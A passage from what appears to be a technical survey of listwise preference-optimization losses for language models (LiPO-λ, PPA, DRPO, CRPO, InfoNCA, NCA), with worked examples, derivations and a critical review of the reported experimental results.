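RSO improved the training pairs but kept pairwise losses. The Plackett–Luce losses used whole rankings but ignored how far apart the responses were in quality. Search-engine researchers had worked on both limitations since the early 2000s. In February 2024 Liu and colleagues at Google, many of whom had also written the RSO paper, tested seven ranking losses from search research on language models. They called the framework listwise preference optimization (LiPO).

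### Responses as documents

Search engines learn to score documents from labels of each document's relevance to the query. LiPO treats the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents, with s as the relevance score and the quality label ψ as the relevance label. Any ranking loss that takes a list of labels and a list of scores can then train a language model, and several alignment methods are older ranking losses under new names. The last column gives each loss for candidates A to D, whose scores s are 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.

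| Loss in the search literature | Type | Alignment method | Loss on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankSVM (2002) | Pairwise hinge | SLiC with reference-normalised scores | 4.5 |
| RankNet (2005) | Pairwise logistic | DPO | 3.75 |
| ListNet (2007) | Softmax cross-entropy over the list | InfoNCA, with different targets | 1.38 |
| ListMLE (2008) | Plackett–Luce likelihood | DPO's listwise form | 2.94 |
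| LambdaLoss (2018) | Weighted pairwise logistic | LiPO-λ | 0.32 |

The losses have different scales, so a smaller number in the last column doesn't mean a better fit.

The analogy is limited because a search engine shows its users the sorted list, while a language model in use writes one response. Ranking the candidates well is useful only if it makes the model more likely to write good responses.

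### Discounted cumulative gain and LiPO-λ

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, comes from a standard measure of search quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG). If τ(i) is the position of candidate i when the model sorts the list by s, then

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{D(\tau(i))},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1,\qquad D(\tau)=\log_2(1+\tau)$$

The gain G grows with a candidate's label and the discount D grows with its position in the list, so a good candidate contributes most at the top. The gains of A, B, C and D are 0.87, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07. The model's scores put them in the order A, C, D, B, which gives a DCG of 1.39. The label order would give 1.43, the highest possible value. The normalised version, NDCG, is the first value divided by the second, 0.97 here.

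DCG can't serve as a loss directly. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a small change in a score usually leaves it unchanged, and its gradient is zero. LambdaLoss gets around this by keeping the pairwise logistic loss and weighting each pair by its importance for DCG. If candidates i and j swapped positions, DCG would change by

$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|\,(G_i-G_j)\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(j))}\right)\right|$$

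because only their two terms in the sum would be different. The LiPO-λ loss uses this change as the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

With every weight set to 1, this loss is DPO on all pairs in the list. The weights depend on the candidates' positions in the full list and change during training as the model reorders it.

| Pair, better candidate first | Lead in s | DPO loss | Weight | LiPO-λ loss |
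|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| B, C | −1 | 1.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B, D | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| All pairs | | 3.75 | | 0.32 |

The misordered pair B and C, which are nearly tied, makes up 35% of the DPO loss but only 8% of the LiPO-λ loss, because swapping two candidates of similar quality hardly changes DCG. If the labels contain errors, this weighting is a sensible way to limit their effect.

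The discount also gives little weight to the pair of B and D, which is less welcome because their labels are far apart, at 0.6 and 0.1, and they are ranked in the wrong order. They sit in the last two positions, where the discount is nearly flat. The pairs with C and D push B's score up with a combined strength of 0.034, and the pair with A pushes it down with a strength of 0.036. B, the second-best response, therefore stays at the bottom of the list, while all-pairs DPO would raise it with a strength of 1.17. On this list, LiPO-λ mostly raises A and lowers C and D.

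### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used the T5 model with 770 million parameters on Reddit TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the SFT model. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model then compared every response with every other, and a response's label was its average probability of winning:

$$\psi_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(y_k\succ y_i)$$

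Since one response's win is another's loss, the labels in each list average about 0.5 however good the responses are, so they measure quality only relative to the other candidates. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the list size, which SLiC-HF's tournament avoided.

The DPO baseline trained on all pairs from the same lists, so it differs from LiPO-λ only in the weights. The table gives win rates, in per cent, against the target responses. The proxy is the ranking model that produced the labels, and the judge is PaLM 2-L.

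| Loss | TL;DR: proxy | TL;DR: judge | Helpful: proxy | Helpful: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (pointwise) | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy (pointwise) | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
| Softmax, labelled "NCE" | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| Logistic, all pairs (DPO) | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
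| Plackett–Luce, labelled "DPO (PL), PRO" | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

LiPO-λ came first in every column, but its lead over DPO is more certain in some than in others. On the Helpful data, the judge's scores put it 3.1 points ahead, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1 point either way, so the gain is clear. On TL;DR, the judge's scores put it only 1.2 points ahead, and the intervals overlap (67.2 to 69.3 for LiPO-λ, 65.9 to 68.3 for DPO). The proxy's gaps of 2.1 and 1.5 points exceed its intervals, but the proxy also supplied the training labels.

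The intervals are about as wide as chance variation in the test prompts alone would make them, so they probably exclude variation between training runs. Differences between experimental set-ups can also be larger than LiPO-λ's gain on TL;DR. In the RSO experiments, DPO on pairs from eight SFT samples reached 69.02% with a PaLM 2-L judge, higher than LiPO-λ's figure here.

The pointwise losses did worst. Liu and colleagues concluded that label values are not enough without comparisons between responses. The choice of target probably also contributed. Squared error is lowest when s equals the label, and with β = 0.05 a label of 0.5 requires the response's log-probability to rise by 10. This loss therefore raises the probability of mediocre and even poor samples. For a label of 0.5, sigmoid cross-entropy is lowest at s = 0, so it raises the probability of only the better half of the list. It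 did better than squared error on both datasets.

### The rows labelled PRO and NCE

Two rows are named after published methods but do not test them as published. The Plackett–Luce row fairly tests DPO's listwise form but not PRO, because it lacks PRO's length-normalised scores, temperatures and SFT term.

The "NCE" row stands for the method now usually called InfoNCA, which also trains with a softmax over the list. Liu and colleagues set each response's target to its share of the summed labels. Eight labels that average 0.5 sum to 4, so even a response with a label of 0.9 has a target of only 22.5%, or 1.8 times an equal share. Once the model matches these targets, the loss stops changing its probabilities. InfoNCA exponentiates the rewards first, with an adjustable constant that can concentrate the target on the best responses. The row is therefore evidence against one choice of targets,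 but little evidence about InfoNCA. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the dense labels, since the softmax loss works best on data such as clicks, where most labels are zero.

### Human ratings and the smaller tests

Human raters saw a larger difference than PaLM 2-L did. Three raters judged each item and chose the best of three responses, with the remainder going to ties:

| Test | DPO, all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
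|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770M model | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Helpful, 770M model | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| TL;DR, 11B model | 25% | 19% | 27% |

On TL;DR with the small model, raters chose LiPO-λ about twice as often as DPO, and its average quality rating was 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for DPO. With the 11B model, the advantage almost disappeared, with ratings of 3.90 and 3.86. The gaps at that size were also small with PaLM 2-L as the judge. LiPO-λ scored 83.79% and DPO 82.38% on TL;DR, and they scored 69.81% and 68.81% on the Helpful data, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases.

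Liu and colleagues also tested on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations in which people had ranked the replies. They kept the prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left 2,600 for training and 155 for validation. LiPO-λ won 27.10% of comparisons with the target, DPO 25.48% and the Plackett–Luce loss 23.54%. The gap between LiPO-λ and DPO is about 2.5 prompts out of 155, too few to separate the methods. The labels carried no information about quality gaps, because every list of three gets the same labels, 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17. Any real advantage for LiPO-λ here would therefore have to come mainly from the position discount.

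Liu and colleagues also replaced the gain, the discount or both with constants in the weight. The full DCG weight worked best on both datasets, which supports their claim that the two parts should be used together. Later experiments with other ways of optimising NDCG give less support to the exact form of the gain and discount.

### Optimising NDCG through a soft sort

Another approach replaces the sorting step inside NDCG with a smooth approximation and trains on the result. Yang Zhao, Yixin Wang and Mingzhang Yin introduced such a method in October 2024 as Ordinal Preference Optimization. They renamed it Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) in the published version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025).

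Sorting amounts to multiplying the list by a permutation matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if candidate j belongs in position i and 0 otherwise. PPA uses a relaxation called NeuralSort, which turns these zeros and ones into fractions:

$$\hat P_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left[\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j-\sum_{k}|s_j-s_k|}{t}\right]$$

The softmax runs over the candidates j, and the temperature t controls how close the fractions come to a true sort. Each row sums to 1, but the columns may not, so some candidates would count for more than others. A procedure called Sinkhorn scaling rescales rows and columns in turn until all of them sum to 1. The loss is then the negative of an approximate NDCG:

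$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPA}}=-\frac{1}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_j \hat P_{ij}\,G_j}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

For the four candidates with t = 1, the first position is 62% A, 30% C, 7% D and 1% B. Its expected gain is 0.67, lower than A's own gain of 0.87. The approximate NDCG is 0.91, compared with a true value of 0.97. A small rise in A's score increases A's share of the first position, so the loss now has a useful gradient.

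Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO can reach a low loss without ranking the list correctly. With two responses, a loss below log 2, or 0.69, means that the better one leads, but this does not hold for longer lists. In the example, the average DPO loss over the six pairs is 0.63 even though two pairs are in the wrong order, because wide leads in the easy pairs offset the errors. In their measurements, PPA corrected more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO or LiPO-λ. Their proof that this should happen assumes that the leads follow normal distributions.

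Their training data contained eight responses per prompt, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They compared each trained model with its SFT version with a different reward model, with ArmoRM itself, and on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The Mistral-7B column comes from the 2024 version of the paper. The scores are percentages.

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, average of four tests | Mistral-7B, average of four tests | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval |
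|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst response only | 57.09 | 67.38 | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.68 | 78.25 | 59.64 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 59.69 | 79.28 | 60.20 |
| Plackett–Luce | 58.24 | 79.35 | 59.83 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.84 | 80.71 | 60.38 |
| PPA | 60.17 | 80.85 | 61.32 |

PPA has the highest score in each column, but it leads LiPO-λ by 1.3, 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the tables have no error bars. LiPO-λ beats all-pairs DPO by 0.2, 2.5 and 0.7 points. On Mistral-7B, training DPO on eight responses instead of one pair raised its average by 10.9 points, far more than any change of loss on the same eight responses did.

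Longer answers may account for part of that gain. Zhao and colleagues report that the average length of the Mistral-7B model's AlpacaEval answers was 828 after SFT, 877 after DPO on one pair, 1,054 after DPO on all pairs and 1,120 after PPA. AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, and these win rates don't appear to be adjusted for length.

In a human evaluation, 20 raters compared 300 pairs of outputs across three match-ups. They preferred PPA to the SFT model 68% of the time, to DPO 55% of the time and to LiPO-λ 54% of the time. If each match-up had about 100 pairs, only the preference over the SFT model is clearly different from an even split.

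In the ablations, lower temperatures brought the approximation closer to true NDCG but made the trained model worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a more exact version has flat stretches with no gradient and forces an order on good responses with nearly equal labels. Using the label itself as the gain, instead of 2^ψ − 1, hardly changed the result. Removing Sinkhorn scaling did much more harm, cutting the win rate measured by the independent reward model from 64.25% to 57.32%. The loss may work as much because it is smooth and uses the whole list as because it approximates NDCG.

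### Sorting networks and the effect of the score

Also in October 2024, Zhou, Wang and Yu proposed direct ranking preference optimization (DRPO) in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*. DRPO approximates the sort with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. At each comparison, an ordinary sorting network either swaps the two items or leaves them in place. DRPO blends the two outcomes in proportions that depend on the difference in scores. Multiplying the blends gives a soft permutation matrix whose rows and columns already sum to 1, so it needs no Sinkhorn scaling.

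DRPO also changes the score. Instead of s, it uses

$$\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}+\tau\,q(y)-\beta\,V_{q(y)}$$

where q(y) is the response's position in the ranking, starting from 0 for the best, and V is a running average of the log-probability per token at that position. Each lower position gets a bonus of τ, so a better response has to lead a worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between their ranks. BRIO used the same kind of margin in 2022.

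In an independent test of LiPO, Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen1.5 models on Anthropic's dialogue data with eight responses per prompt. They ran PRO and the listwise form of DPO separately. The figures are win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | 0.5B model | 1.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.27% | 37.43% |
| DPO, one pair | 28.26% | 47.60% |
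| DPO, all pairs | 33.90% | 56.15% |
| DPO's listwise form | 35.65% | 55.09% |
| PRO | 28.37% | 37.59% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.59% | 62.95% |
| DRPO | 42.80% | 69.08% |

LiPO-λ beat all-pairs DPO by 6.8 points on the larger model, more than the reported spread of 2 to 3 points. On the smaller model, the gap of 1.7 points is within the spread of about 4. PRO was no better than SFT on the larger model and scored 17.5 points below DPO's listwise form, which supports putting PRO and listwise DPO in separate rows.

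DRPO's lead over LiPO-λ came mostly from the new score. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that score with s in DRPO on the 0.5B model, the win rate fell to 38.30%, which is within the spread of LiPO-λ's 35.59%. Judged by a reward model, the two were nearly equal, at 53.91% and 53.71%. The new score also raised the win rate of an older method, PiRank, from 26.08% to 42.35%, close to DRPO's. The choice of discount function made no measurable difference. Four versions, from the inverse square root of the rank to the inverse square, all scored between 40% and 44%, with spreads of 4 to 5 points.

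Zhou and colleagues trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback with four responses per prompt. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, LiPO-λ won 25.3% of comparisons, DRPO 26.5% and DPO 15.1%. On MT-Bench they scored 7.4, 7.3 and 7.3 out of 10, so the large gain over DPO appears on only one of the two benchmarks. DPO usually trains on one pair per prompt from this dataset, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra responses.

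### Later weighting schemes

LambdaLoss allows weights other than the one in LiPO-λ. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried several of them on a task where it is easy to say how important each pair is. A model trained mostly in English often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. For each prompt, they therefore ranked four responses in this order: preferred in the prompt's language, preferred in English, rejected in the prompt's language, rejected in English. Their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), also adds a likelihood term on the top response.

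Their main weight, nDCG2, depends on the distance between the two candidates in the current ranking:

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{nDCG2}}_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+m)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(2+m)}\right),\qquad m=|\tau(i)-\tau(j)|$$

It gives the most weight to neighbours, wherever they are in the list. In the example, B and D are neighbours at the bottom, and their pair now accounts for 45% of the loss, up from 9% under LiPO-λ. The share from the near tie between B and C falls to 5%. Training then raises B's score with a net strength of 0.11, which corrects the large error that LiPO-λ gives little weight.

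Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 3,000 UltraFeedback examples per language, less a tenth held out for testing. These are the win rates against the SFT model for Llama-3-8B on a translated AlpacaEval:

| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an SFT term, pairs within each language | 60.37% | 60.37% | 65.96% | 46.95% | 36.89% |
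| CRPO | 62.36% | 68.40% | 68.81% | 62.17% | 55.65% |

The gains are largest in Swahili and Bengali, where DPO made the model worse than SFT. CRPO also trains on pairs that cross the two languages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. An ablation isolates it by giving all pairs in the same lists equal weights, which lowered the win rates and made the model drift back towards English. The LiPO-λ weight, nDCG2 and a combination of the two all beat equal weights, but none of the three was best throughout. This is stronger evidence for weighting than the small gaps in LiPO's own TL;DR results, though the researchers set the labels by hand for a task in which some errors plainly matter more than others.

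λ-DPO, from *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025), is a different method. Its λ sets the mixture of preference dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and its loss is a softmax cross-entropy like ListNet's.

### How much list size matters

Liu and colleagues found that most losses improved when they moved from two responses per prompt to more, and that only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew to eight. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2-0.5B. They kept the best and the worst response in every list and added random ones from between. The figures are win rates against the SFT model according to the independent reward model:

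| Loss | 2 responses | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.75% | 63.26% | 63.03% | 63.82% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 63.44% | 63.79% | 63.64% | 62.68% |
| Plackett–Luce | 60.14% | 63.57% | 62.78% | 63.03% |
| LiPO-λ | 60.85% | 61.10% | 62.09% | 62.30% |
| PPA | 61.94% | 62.91% | 64.02% | 64.25% |

LiPO-λ again improved at every step, but by only 1.5 points in total, and all-pairs DPO outperformed it with four or more responses. DPO and the Plackett–Luce loss got nearly all their benefit from the first two extra responses. The hinge loss did not improve with longer lists.

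Longer lists also require more computation. On Mistral-7B, training on eight responses per prompt with all-pairs DPO took about 12 hours 40 minutes, while training on one pair per prompt took 3 hours 28 minutes. Almost all of the extra time goes into computing the log-probabilities of the responses rather than the loss itself. Neither comparison gave the pairwise method the same amount of computation, for example by training it on four times as many prompts with two responses each. The gain from a longer list therefore combines the effect of comparing more responses to one prompt with the effect of training on more text.

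Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, held the number of optimisation steps fixed instead. They used lists of five responses and Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the trained model's log-probability per token reproduced the target ranking. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after the Plackett–Luce version. The two best variants of their own method, f-RPO, reached 0.149 and 0.165. The listwise loss still did slightly better than the pairwise loss with equal steps, but a step on lists of five may process more text than a step on pairs. All the trained models still ranked responses poorly.

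One of those variants calls into question LiPO's finding that pointwise losses don't work. For a list of four, its loss comes to

$$-\tfrac12\big[0.50\,\sigma(s_1)+0.25\,\sigma(s_2)-0.11\,\sigma(s_3)-0.64\,\sigma(s_4)\big]$$

with the responses numbered from best to worst. Each term contains only one response's score, and the ranking enters through the fixed weights. On AlpacaEval, a 1.5B Qwen model trained with this loss on lists of five beat its untrained base model 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the Plackett–Luce loss, according to GPT-4.1 mini. On an 8B Llama model the figures were 55% and 49%. Haldar and colleagues did not include LiPO-λ among their baselines, so nobody has yet compared the two directly.

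## Noise-contrastive alignment with reward values: InfoNCA and NCA, February 2024

LiPO borrowed its losses from search engines. In the same month, *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derived a listwise loss from a method for estimating probability distributions, with the aim of training directly on ratings. When a prompt had four rated responses, developers usually ran DPO on the best one and a random other, which discarded two responses and all the ratings. The paper's two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, use every response. InfoNCA is the softmax loss that did poorly as a LiPO baseline, where its targets were nearly equal.

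### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

Many statistical models assign each outcome a positive score instead of a probability. Converting scores to probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all outcomes, which can take far too much computation. Maximum likelihood estimation fails without this step, because raising all the scores together would increase the likelihood without limit.

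Gutmann and Hyvärinen, in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010), avoided the sum by turning estimation into classification. The method mixes real data with samples from a known noise distribution and trains a classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives an outcome y this probability of being real:

$$P(\text{real}\mid y)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y)+p_{\mathrm{noise}}(y)}$$

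Suppose a word makes up 30% of the data and 10% of the noise. In an equal mix of the two, 75% of its occurrences come from the data. A classifier that has learned this figure has also learned that the word is three times as common in the data as in the noise. The noise probability is known, so multiplying it by three gives the data probability.

In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that with unlimited data the estimate is correct and sums to 1 without any constraint. The noise must cover every outcome that occurs in the data. It should also resemble the data, because the classifier learns little when the two are easy to tell apart.

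van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used a version called InfoNCE, which hides one real sample among several noise samples and trains the classifier to find it. The classifier's answer is a softmax over the samples' scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a softmax, so InfoNCE recovers the ratio of data to noise only up to a constant factor.

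InfoNCA and NCA also make different assumptions. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studied distributions that depend on an input, as a response depends on a prompt. They showed that classifying samples one at a time, as NCA does, gives the right answer only if the model's scores can be normalised in the same way for every input. Picking the real sample out of a list, the list approach that InfoNCA uses, works without that condition.

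### Deriving InfoNCA

In alignment, the distribution to learn is the optimal policy π*, which RSO also tried to sample from, and the noise distribution is the reference model. The ratio of π* to the reference model is e^{r/α}/Z(x), where α is the strength of the KL penalty. Here β only scales the score s, whereas DPO uses one constant for both purposes.

Imagine a list of K responses to one prompt. One comes from the optimal policy, at a random position ν, and the other K − 1 come from the reference model. The probability of such a list is

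$$\pi^*(y_\nu\mid x)\prod_{i\neq\nu}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_\nu\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_\nu\mid x)}\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The product on the right is the same for every position ν, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the positions. The constant Z(x) cancels too, which leaves

$$P(\nu\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_K)=\frac{e^{r_\nu/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

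The probability that a response is the one from the optimal policy is therefore a softmax of the rewards. The language model's estimate of this probability is a softmax of its own scores, s.

Maximum likelihood would fit the second softmax to lists that really contain a sample from the optimal policy, which nobody has. Chen and colleagues instead take all K responses from the reference model and weight each by how much more likely it is under the optimal policy, e^{r/α}/Z(x). They estimate Z(x) by averaging e^{r/α} over the list, and the weights become the softmax of rewards:

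$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The first fraction is a soft label, a target share for each response. With α = 0.25 and the quality labels as rewards, the four candidates have these shares:

| Candidate | Quality label | Target share | Model's share | Effect of training on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
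| A | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.46 | Raises it, strength 0.19 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Raises it, strength 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | Lowers it, strength 0.15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.17 | Lowers it, strength 0.14 |

The loss is 1.17. Its minimum is 0.96, reached when the model's shares equal the targets. At that point the gaps in s equal the gaps in reward divided by α, so s is 1.2 higher for A than for B and 0.4 higher for B than for C. DPO's loss on the same pairs would keep falling as the gaps in s grew.

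The temperature α controls how much of the target weight goes to the best response. At α = 1 the targets are 0.35, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.16, not far from equal. At α = 0.1, A's target is 0.94.

### DPO as a special case

As α approaches zero, the best response's target approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The loss becomes the negative logarithm of the model's share for the best response, which is 0.79 for A. This is the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss. With only two responses it is

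$$-\log\frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

which is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore InfoNCA with two responses and hard labels, and this derivation reaches it without the Bradley–Terry model. InfoNCA also inherits DPO's preference displacement, because its loss depends only on differences between scores.

### NCA and absolute likelihood

Chen and colleagues suspected that this dependence on differences was the main reason DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses. NCA removes it by judging one response at a time. Toss a coin, and take a response from the optimal policy if it lands heads and from the reference model if it lands tails. Given the response, the chance that it came from the optimal policy is

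$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\pi^*(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r/\alpha}}{Z(x)+e^{r/\alpha}}$$

If the trained model's probability is the reference model's multiplied by e^s, the model's own estimate of this chance is σ(s). Estimating Z(x) from the list as before gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

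The first term raises a response's score with a weight equal to its soft label, and the second lowers it with a weight of 1/K. The two forces balance at s = log(K·w), so every response has its own best score:

| Candidate | Current s | Best s under NCA |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.65 |
| D | 0 | −2.25 |

NCA's optimal scores have the same gaps between them as InfoNCA's, but NCA also fixes their level. If all four log-probabilities fell by 10, every s would fall by 5. InfoNCA's loss would stay at 1.17, while NCA's would rise from 1.34 to 4.41. Training with NCA would then push all four scores back up, A's most strongly.

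A score of zero means that the model gives a response the same probability as the reference model does. Since σ(s) equals e^s/(e^s + 1), NCA in effect compares each response with a fixed option whose score is 0. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) repaired InfoNCE in a similar way, by adding an "anchor" class for lists that contain no real sample, which removes the unknown constant. This made the estimates more accurate, but in experiments on learning image and other representations it did not improve performance on later tasks, so fixing the constant isn't automatically useful.

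In theory, InfoNCA and NCA lead to the same model, because a language model's probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the constant that InfoNCA leaves undetermined. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, likewise point out that the ratios between a target policy's probabilities identify it uniquely. This argument requires enough responses to cover the whole distribution, but training uses only a handful per prompt.

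NCA's theory also has a gap. It requires the average of e^s over the reference model's responses to be 1. A language model meets this condition automatically if β = 1. With a smaller β, such as the 0.01 and 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, only the unchanged reference model meets it exactly.

For a pair of responses with hard labels, NCA becomes

$$-\log\sigma(s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l)$$

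As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes, the preferred response's best score is then log 2, or 0.69, and the rejected response's score has no lower limit. With β = 0.1, a score of 0.69 corresponds to a rise of about 7 in log-probability. The TRL library includes this loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the loss's last two terms prevent probabilities from collapsing, but the first term does this, and the last two lower both scores.

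### Four rated responses against pairs

Chen and colleagues tested both losses on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses that GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. They started from an SFT version of Mistral-7B and trained for one epoch. GPT-4 graded the resulting models on MT-bench, which is scored out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which reports a win rate as a percentage. People also compared each model's MT-bench answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

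| Method | Training data per prompt | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO | Best response and a random other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0% |
| DPO | Best response against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1% |
| DPO | All six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | Four rated responses | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9% |
| NCA | Four rated responses | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4% |

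Two other methods trained on preferences came close. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, scored 7.45 and 90.62. KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each response, scored 7.12 and 91.93.

InfoNCA had the highest score on both benchmarks, but NCA beat DPO only on MT-bench. The differences between the methods are less clear in the human evaluation. The percentages are consistent with 160 judgements, two for each of MT-bench's 80 questions. If there were 160 judgements and each was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as InfoNCA's would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as NCA's about 2% of the time. DPO trained on pairs of the best response and each of the others did about as well as InfoNCA and NCA.

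Chen and colleagues argue that DPO on all pairs does worse because it lacks InfoNCA's guarantee of reaching the optimal policy. This explanation is doubtful, since all-pairs DPO has a similar guarantee if preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Zhao and colleagues later got a large gain on Mistral-7B by training DPO on all pairs, although they used eight responses per prompt and a different source of labels.

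The extra responses did help InfoNCA and NCA. Chen and colleagues kept the best response and varied how many others they added:

| Loss and benchmark | 2 responses | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

It is much less clear that the ratings themselves helped. At the default temperature of α = 0.01, a one-point lead on a ten-point scale makes a response's target e^100 times as large. Even if the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same lead would give a factor of e^10, about 22,000. The best response therefore had practically the whole target, except where several tied for best and shared it. With two responses, InfoNCA at this setting is nearly DPO, and its scores of 7.38 and 90.7 are close to DPO's. The gain from using four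 responses is therefore evidence that contrasting the best response with several others in one term helps. Chen and colleagues also found that α affected the results less than β did.

### The reference model in the score

The same experiments also tested scoring without a reference model, a choice on which earlier methods disagreed. RRHF and PRO score responses this way, by log-probability, and rely on an SFT term for stability. Chen and colleagues used log-probability without length normalisation as the score in both InfoNCA and NCA. The KL column gives the distance from the SFT model.

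| Score in the loss | InfoNCA, MT-bench | KL | NCA, MT-bench | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β log(π_θ/π_ref) | 7.63 | 0.47 | 7.52 | 0.39 |
| β log π_θ | 4.65 | 4.39 | 5.82 | 3.32 |
| β log π_θ, plus an SFT term | 7.15 | 0.26 | 6.88 | 0.09 |

Without the reference model, both losses left the model worse than the 6.45 it started from, though the decline was smaller with NCA than with InfoNCA. The SFT term prevented the decline, as it had for BRIO and RRHF, but it also held the model close to its starting point and recovered only part of the gain.

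### Pairwise NCA against DPO

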